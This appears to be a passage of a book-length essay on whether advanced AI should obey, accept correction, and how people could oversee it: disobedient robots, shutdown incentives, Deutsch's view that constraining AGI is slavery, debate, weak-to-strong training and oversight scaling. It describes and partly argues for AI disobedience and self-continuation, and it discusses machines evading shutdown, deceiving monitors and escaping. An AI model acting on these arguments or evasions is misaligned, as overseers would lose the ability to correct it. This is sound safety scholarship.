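Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that gradually infers its owner's preferences from the orders it receives. They proved that always obeying is best only if the owner never makes a mistake. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of its owner can do better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are in the owner's interest.

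A machine's picture of what people want may be wrong, though. A delivery robot might know that its owner cares about speed and cost but not that they also care about noise. If the owner orders it to take a slow, expensive route that avoids a hospital, the robot treats the order as a mistake, because no sensible balance of speed and cost favours that route. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots missing a relevant factor disobeyed too often, and that some would have done better to obey every order. Robots that considered irrelevant factors as well as the relevant ones erred towards obedience, but still learned to do better than a robot that always obeyed.

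Milli and colleagues suggest a test based on this difference. The robot follows its first ten orders and records how often it would have disobeyed. If it would have disobeyed often, its model of the owner is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. The test doesn't help when the model fits the early orders but fails on a later, more important one.

### Building in the acceptance of correction

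Many safety researchers conclude that a machine should accept correction whether or not it thinks people have better judgement. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called this property corrigibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a version of their definition in which a corrigible machine shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking and doesn't try to cause its own shutdown. Any machine it builds must also obey shutdown commands.

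Deferring can lose value when the machine is right. In the table's last row, it loses an average of 0.05*v* per decision. But the table assumes that the machine has the right aims. Suppose instead that its aims might be wrong, in which case the action it favours is certain to be harmful. A person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time would block that action nine times out of ten. Deferring is then better overall if the chance of wrong aims is more than about 5 per cent, so people who can't confidently put the chance below that should want the machine to defer, even if it usually has better judgement.

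The machine may not agree to be corrected, because it could be certain that its aims are right. Its makers would therefore have to build it to accept correction, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

A points system shows part of the difficulty. Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing a task. If it gets nothing for being shut down, it has a reason to disable the shutdown switch. If it gets 12, it has a reason to provoke people into pressing it. At 10 it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch, which Soares and colleagues wanted it to do. *The Veto Variable* still describes building a machine that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

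*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts changes to the goal. Unlike the off-switch game, this doesn't require the machine to already want what people want. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making corrigibility the machine's only goal. In one example, the machine finds a fridge door open and decides to close it, partly because its owner could easily reopen it, but also checks what the owner wants.

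Engineers could also reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that corrigibility could become stable this way, because a machine that mostly accepts correction would help people fix whatever was still wrong with it. But training can reward only the behaviour that engineers see, and a machine might behave identically throughout training whether it accepts correction on principle or only until it can safely refuse.

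It is also hard to say what a corrigible machine should do. A surgical robot that stopped halfway through an operation as soon as someone asked could kill the patient. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. It drops the rule that a machine must not cause a shutdown request, since a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage such a request. But the more exceptions the makers allow, the more the machine has to decide for itself whether to obey.

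### Deutsch's case against obedience

Deutsch objects to making a thinking machine obedient. He distinguishes today's AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a machine that can create explanations as people do. The summary in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin includes the claims that AGIs are people and that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. Gizmodo quotes an essay in which he says that treating AGIs like other programs would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny".

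David Deutsch says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not carrying out prompts. If so, a machine that could never question the motives its makers gave it would not be thinking as a person does. It might not be possible to test whether a machine can question its motives. Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021) quotes him comparing such a test to a compulsory school course in disobedience.

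On this view, coercion is dangerous as well as wrong. An enslaved person has good reason to rebel, and may succeed if they are as capable as their captors. A mind that can't criticise its own goals can't correct them when they are wrong. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) wants AGIs to be free to form their own conjectures. The book's editor noted that several other contributors would consider this dangerous. According to Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, Deutsch believes AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

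A defender of oversight can accept that an AGI would be a person and still deny that overseeing it would be slavery. Free societies limit what people can do with dangerous powers without controlling what they think. Surgeons, pilots and presidents are subject to inspection and removal, but they are not slaves. An AGI that could run a thousand copies of itself at ten times human speed would have more power than any of them. It would be more dangerous than one of us even if its mind were like ours, so stricter limits would be reasonable.

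This reply justifies limits on what a machine does, but not a design that makes it want to be corrected forever. To justify that design, the defender has to add that engineers can't avoid influencing a machine's first motives. Children begin with a capacity for affection that evolution gave them, while a machine begins with whatever its design and training produce. Deutsch could answer that giving someone a starting character is very different from preventing them from ever changing it. That is a serious objection to permanent corrigibility, but less so if people relax the limits as they gain good evidence of how the machine behaves and have a fair way to decide when to relax them.

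What people owe such a machine may also depend on whether it has experiences. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2017) suggests that people's sense of obligation to respect the machine's interests would depend largely on whether they thought it was conscious. Shutdown might be less serious for a machine than death is for a person, because engineers could save its state and restart it later.

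### Would equals rather bargain than fight?

Some people think an AGI with different goals would probably leave us alone even if it weren't corrigible. In nature, powerful creatures with conflicting interests often cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another. Ethiopian wolves, for example, walk among gelada monkeys and usually ignore their young, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents when the monkeys are nearby. Rival companies and even criminal gangs often divide up a market because fighting over it would leave them worse off. Greater ability would make it easier for a machine to destroy us, but also easier for it to avoid us or trade with us, so on this argument greater ability alone is no reason to expect it to destroy us.

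These examples show that conflicting goals needn't lead to war, but they are a poor guide to how often such goals do, since many species that humans destroyed are no longer around to count. Intelligence doesn't guarantee a bargain either. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that people have failed to avoid many disastrous wars, for example because they couldn't make credible promises or misjudged what the other side could do.

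Fear of being attacked first can also prevent a bargain. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust a machine or try to shut it down, and the machine either cooperates or fights. If the machine would gain at least as much by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating with them, the only equilibrium is that people try to shut it down and it fights back.

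The argument is most persuasive if the two sides will stay roughly equal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues the opposite for unequal sides, and a standard explanation of war shows why even expecting inequality can lead to conflict. Suppose people and machines are competing for permanent control of something worth 100. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a fight and would lose 10 by fighting, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a fight. Both would do better by splitting it equally and getting 50 each.

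Now suppose both sides know that the machines will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. The machines would then expect 80 from a fight and could reject any deal that gave people more than 20. If the machines can't commit to keeping this year's equal split, people must choose between fighting now for an expected 40 and accepting at most 20 next year. People therefore have a reason to attack while the two sides are still equal, and the machines have a reason to expect an attack.

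An agreement could prevent this if the machines couldn't break it later, perhaps because people kept control of the computers the machines ran on. But people would have to keep that control even after the machines became better than people at finding ways around it.

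## What can oversight rest on if machines are far beyond us?

If a machine were far beyond us, no expert could judge its plans by repeating its reasoning. The machine would also no longer have reason to defer to people on the grounds that their judgement is better. People would need methods that work even when the overseer is much weaker than the machine. Most proposals start from the hope that checking an answer is easier than finding it.

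### Checking an answer without finding it

Suppose you have to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. If you try the primes in order, you will reject 22 of them before you reach 83. If you are given 83 and 97, you can check them with one multiplication, whether they came from a child or a superintelligence.

Claims like this are the easiest for a weak overseer to check, because everyone agrees on what counts as a correct answer and a short calculation can show whether an answer is correct. The same is true of a formal proof, which a small program can check however clever its author was.

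A claim about long-run effects can be much harder to check than to produce. Suppose a machine designs a drug in an afternoon, and the drug will kill 1 patient in 10,000 after ten years. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these deaths, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 patients for ten years. Animal tests or computer models could give quicker results, but researchers would then have to assume that those results apply to people.

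Vague goals cause a different problem. If a health minister asks for "a better hospital", no calculation settles whether a plan provides one. The minister may discover what they wanted only when they see a result they dislike, such as waiting times that fell because the hospital turned away difficult patients.

Overseers also often need to know that a plan contains nothing harmful. To establish that, someone has to rule out harm in every step, whereas finding one harmful step is enough to show that a plan is bad.

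### Certificates instead of explanations

Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that a machine doing consequential reasoning should have to state the claims a decision depends on in a form that a program can check, with a proof or another certificate for each claim. Independent auditors could then check the claims without relying on the machine's own account of its reasoning, such as a chain of thought, which may not match the process that produced the answer.

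For example, a machine might design a railway timetable and prove that no two trains will ever be on the same section of track. A checking program could verify the proof even if nobody understood how the machine had arranged the trains. A more intelligent machine still could not get a false proof accepted, as long as the checker had no bugs and the machine could not tamper with it.

Park concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or answer a badly specified question. On the railway, the proof might rely on the false premise that trains brake as well on wet rails as on dry ones. The machine might have minimised running costs when passengers wanted frequent trains. And a timetable with no trains would satisfy the safety condition. A more capable machine might be better at finding such gaps in a specification.

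Somebody therefore has to read the statement of what the machine proved. Park describes an automated attempt to formalise the unit distance proof in Lean that used placeholder structures, which Lean accepted even though they proved nothing. Another team completed a formal proof by assuming the two deepest results it needed. A mathematician can easily see what is missing in such cases, but an official who sees only that Lean accepted the file cannot. Park is mainly concerned that the United States is cutting the training of people who could spot such gaps.

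Certificates are most useful for claims that people can state exactly, such as "this program never reads a patient's file without permission." Nobody has an exact definition of a good economy or of harm to a person, so a certificate could cover only part of what matters in most important decisions.

### Debate: following one disputed line

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for claims that people can judge in small pieces but not as a whole. Two AI systems each give an answer, then argue in front of a human judge by taking turns making short statements. The judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

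In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Bob wins if his claim about the express service is true and Alice has no answer to it, so the judge doesn't have to compare every fact about the two places.

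Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose the case for a plan rests on ten sub-claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million small claims at the bottom. At each level, the opponent picks one sub-claim to dispute as false, and the debate continues there. The judge reads at most 60 sub-claims, ten per level, and settles only the last one disputed. The judge also has to check that each set of ten would, if true, support the claim above it.

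One line of argument can be evidence about the other 999,999 small claims because a strong opponent chose it. If the opponent could have found a worse flaw elsewhere, it would have attacked that instead. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play a game of Go. An amateur who can't evaluate a single move can still count the score at the end and learn something about who plays better.

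### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also prove how powerful debate would be under ideal conditions. They replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one machine supplies evidence for it to check, the judge can answer the questions in NP, which include many that seem much harder. With a debate whose length may also grow polynomially, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of everything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

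For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a trillion and how many of those are below half a trillion. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch an error in a count of billions of primes with simple arithmetic and a test of one number.

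*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of problems, the number of bits of the debate the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and that of a billion is about 30, so an input a thousand times longer would need only about one and a half times as much reading.

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve it. Debate would work in practice only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say people will have to test this for each kind of question. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9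 per cent when debating programs chose the pixels.

A human judge is less reliable than an image classifier that always applies the same rule. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and that a single line of argument may never reach the judge's mistaken premise. People may also be bad at checking inferences that contain words they do not understand. Some conclusions depend on weighing many pieces of weak evidence, and a debate about one piece can distort that weighing. Two advanced debaters might also cooperate to mislead the judge instead of competing.

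### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate also has a problem that would remain even with a perfect judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no way to fix it.

Prime numbers again provide an example. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without revealing its factors. If the number is the product of two large primes, no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can say that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from the quick test that at least one of these ten claims is false, but the honest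 one doesn't know which, and will probably end up disputing a true claim and lose.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why oversight often can't rest on making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. That version may be far too long for the machine to produce, even when the version that another machine can judge is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change the second debater's job. The first debater, the prover, still divides the claim into sub-claims. The second, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each sub-claim is true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right about the direction and loses if it is wrong, and the amount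 grows with the size of the estimator's error.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 in the other. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw, because it can't point to a probability that is wrong.

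This simplifies the real protocol, which has several rounds and larger rewards in the later ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in the full protocol, an honest prover can win if it can answer all its sub-claims and its argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, without needing vastly more computing power.

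An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a few faulty studies will not change the majority. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true is less stable. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being false and no two are ever false together, the argument fails 10 per cent of the time. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

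So overseers could avoid being fooled, but they would have to turn down some good plans. They might have to turn down many, since a long mathematical proof or a large computer program can fail because of one wrong line. The estimator's work also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. The factor is 64 for two sub-claims but about a billion for ten. Three of the researchers also found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early version of the paper, and the July 2026 version uses a corrected definition of stability.

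### Strong students of weak teachers

Debate helps a judge find a stronger system's mistakes. Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalisation accept that a weak supervisor will also make mistakes, and ask whether a strong student can still learn what the supervisor was trying to teach. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023. They trained a large language model on the answers of a much smaller one, including the wrong answers. The small model stood in for human supervisors and the large one for a superintelligence. The large model usually did better than the small one.

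This can happen because the student already has most of the ability it needs. A model that has read millions of film reviews can tell praise from complaint. Even if some of the teacher's labels are wrong, the student may still learn from them that its task is to sort reviews this way.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60, the student it trained scores 72, and the same student would have scored 80 if it had learned from correct answers. The student recovered 12 of the 20 points between 60 and 80, a share of 0.6. The share would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher and 1 if it scored 80.

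The share depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the teacher scores 78 and the ceiling is 80, a lucky gain of one point gives a share of 0.5. The share also doesn't show which mistakes remain. A student that recovers 0.6 could still make all of its teacher's most dangerous errors. This is more likely if those errors follow a pattern, because a strong student can learn the pattern. If human supervisors regularly approve confident but false answers, the student may learn to give them.

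Researchers also need the correct answers to calculate the ceiling in this experiment, and people would lack those answers with a superintelligence. Researchers can test a method on questions they have already solved, but they then have to assume that it works equally well on questions that nobody can answer. If a company asked machines to improve the method, the machines could try thousands of variations and keep whichever recovers the largest share, but people could still confirm the improvement only on questions whose answers they know.

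### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. Language models of different abilities played four games in which one side, the overseer, had to stop the other from misbehaving. The researchers rated the models' general ability on an Elo scale and fitted curves showing how skill at each game changed with it.

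They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer began 400 points below the system. In an ordinary game, a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 10 times out of 11.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side of a debate is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
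| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that another model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Success rates fall further for stronger systems. In a single debate, 51.7 per cent would be hardly better than guessing, since a coin toss between two sides would be right half the time. If the chain had more than one step, the judges must have done better than that at each step.

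The details are more encouraging for debate. In debates about a set of questions on common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the side planting the flaw more than the side looking for it, because stronger models more often wrote a program that worked as intended. The flaws in those working programs were no harder to notice.

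Engels and colleagues conclude that people should choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start, and in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than its opponent. By their formula, a chain of overseers can do worse than a single overseer when it lacks that starting advantage. Suppose neither side has an advantage and skill at the oversight game rises point for point with general ability. A single overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both must succeed, so the chain works only about 6 per cent of the time.

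If the rules give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and the whole chain 58 per cent. With four, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but the whole chain succeeds 52 per cent. Adding steps helps up to a point, after which the added chances of failure outweigh the better odds at each step.

These numbers should not be taken as a forecast for people overseeing a superintelligence. The overseers were language models, the planted flaws were often obvious to people, and an AI that describes an escape in a role-play may be unable to carry one out. The main finding is that the method of oversight can matter as much as the size of the gap. Even so, 58 per cent is very far from the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators require aircraft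 to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours.

### Does mathematics rule out containment?

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can be certain of containing a superintelligence, which they defined as a machine able to run any program on information as complex as the state of the world. To be certain, people would need a procedure that could tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm anyone. They used a theorem of Turing's to argue that no such procedure can exist.

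Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Someone could add a harmful instruction to any harmless program, to run after it finishes. The new program would do harm if and only if the original one stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore also be a perfect test for stopping, so no perfect test for harm can exist.

The argument is valid, but it concerns a test that has to work for every program. People can often prove that a particular program, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 100, stops. Engineers can also refuse to run anything without a proof of safety. They would then reject some harmless programs, but Turing's theorem does not imply that they would have to accept a harmful one. An operator can also cut the power after an hour without knowing whether the program would have stopped by itself.

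Proving that a real superintelligence is harmless would face serious practical obstacles even if Turing's theorem were false. Nobody can state exactly what counts as harm to a person, and the form of a large neural network makes it hard to prove how it will behave.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

In a newer theorem, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*) prove that no machine can be accurate, trusted, and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of these terms. A machine is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. People trust it if they assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

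The proof uses a program that refers to itself. The program sends the machine the question "Will this program always stop?" If the machine outputs yes, the program runs forever. If the machine outputs any other answer, the program stops at once.

An accurate machine can't answer yes, because doing so would make the answer false. So the program stops. People who trust the machine can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops, but the machine can never give that answer. People can therefore solve a problem that the machine can't, so the machine doesn't have human-level reasoning in the strict sense. Engineers could build an improved machine that handles this program, but it would fail in the same way on a new program that consults the improved machine.

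Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to tests for harmful behaviour, so a perfectly accurate and trusted safety inspector would also be unable to clear some programs that people could prove harmless. In another version, a machine needs almost a trillion steps to confirm that a certain program doesn't stop within a trillion steps, while people can confirm it with a short proof.

The theorem is much less of a barrier than its title suggests. A machine that failed on one peculiar program could still be human-level in the ordinary sense. Real machines also make mistakes, so they don't meet the theorem's definition of accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for machines that only have to give roughly correct probabilities, but they describe their results as worst cases and accept that a machine could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

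The trick also works on people. If a program runs forever whenever you say it will stop, you can't correctly say that it will stop, though someone watching you can. The theorem limits what any reasoner can say about a program that depends on that reasoner's answer, so it doesn't identify an ability that people have and machines lack. A second machine that assumed the first was reliable could solve the problem as easily as a person could.

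An inspector that never makes mistakes must sometimes give no answer. Neither result establishes how often that would happen with the programs people want to run. An inspector that approved 95 per cent of the safe programs and no harmful ones would be extremely useful.

### Should people deploy what they can't understand?

All these methods would leave people relying on a machine they do not fully understand. One position is that this is itself a reason not to deploy the machine. Park writes that "nobody can govern" a system nobody understands.

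In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose requiring the person responsible for a safety decision to show that they understand the system and its surroundings, the case for its safety, the decision itself, and why they face this choice and not another. They should be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it.

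The decision-maker also keeps a list of what they do not understand and records whether the decision depends on each item. They can leave any gap the decision doesn't depend on. Otherwise, they have to fill the gap, give good grounds for trusting someone who understands it, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

A small team tried the method for twelve weeks on an imaginary company that wants an AI to write software for its robots. The robots work beside people, so a mistake could injure someone. The team found too many weaknesses in the case for deployment, including that the AI might act faster than anyone could respond, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to invest in better controls and evidence. When they drafted statements of what they understood, they found gaps even in parts of the case they had worked on. They designed tests of understanding but did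 not take them, so nobody yet knows whether the tests work.

Barrett and colleagues note that if people cannot understand a very advanced AI, that may be useful to know. They do not say that people should then refuse to deploy it, but their rule about trusting others suggests why people might. Under that rule, a chief executive can rely on a technical director, who relies on safety engineers, as long as somebody at the end of the chain understands the system. With a superintelligence, there might be nobody who does, or only another machine that people would also have to trust without understanding it.

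People already use things they do not understand, but past results may be weaker evidence of safety for a superintelligence than for a drug. Doctors gave patients general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. They had good evidence that the drugs were fairly safe because they had watched what happened to a great many patients. A superintelligence, unlike an anaesthetic, might recognise a trial and behave differently afterwards. Doctors can also stop using an anaesthetic that turns out to be dangerous, but people might not be able to stop a superintelligence.

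Refusing to deploy a machine also has drawbacks, because the machine might have cured diseases and a country that refuses may fall behind one that doesn't. So a rule against deploying anything people don't understand would be too strict. People could safely let a superintelligence look for the factors of large numbers on an isolated computer, because they could check each answer by multiplication. They would have much less reason to let it run the electricity grid if the grid's safety depended on motives nobody could examine. The case for refusing is strongest where people can neither check the results in time nor reverse the decision.

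### A kind master

On this view, better understanding could eventually justify deployment, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would be a disaster for people even if they knew it was benevolent. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we are lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Most researchers have responded by asking how to make the machines kind, but Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if they were.

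His argument depends on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. For Pettit, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to consider your interests or opinions. They dominate you even if they never use this power. For example, an employee whose manager could dismiss them on a whim has to watch what they say, even if the manager is always friendly.

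A democratic government also interferes in people's lives, but citizens can challenge its decisions and remove it. Sparrow thinks they would have no such check on a superintelligence, because it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. It would not be enough for the machine to ask people what they want and act on their answers, because it could stop asking. By Pettit's test, people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to try to please the machine instead, as dogs try to please their owners.

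The hardest case for him is a machine that is certain never to want to harm people. He admits that this case pushes the idea of domination to its limits, but says people would still be unfree if the machine could harm them whenever it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Even if someone could, they might permanently build in a mistaken idea of people's interests. He concludes that people who believe superintelligence is really possible have a strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

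Someone who thinks freedom is only the absence of actual interference will disagree, because a kind machine might leave them with more choices than they have now. Even someone who accepts Pettit's account could think that ending most disease was worth some loss of freedom. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people might be right to agree to become a machine's pets, but says they should see this as a threat and not a promise.

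Sparrow's argument also depends on the machine's power more than on its intelligence. A mathematician far cleverer than you doesn't dominate you if all they can do is send you proofs. A superintelligence wouldn't dominate people either if it ran on computers they could turn off and only supplied proofs for them to check. But if he is right that it could defeat any limit people placed on it, it would stay in that role only as long as it chose to.
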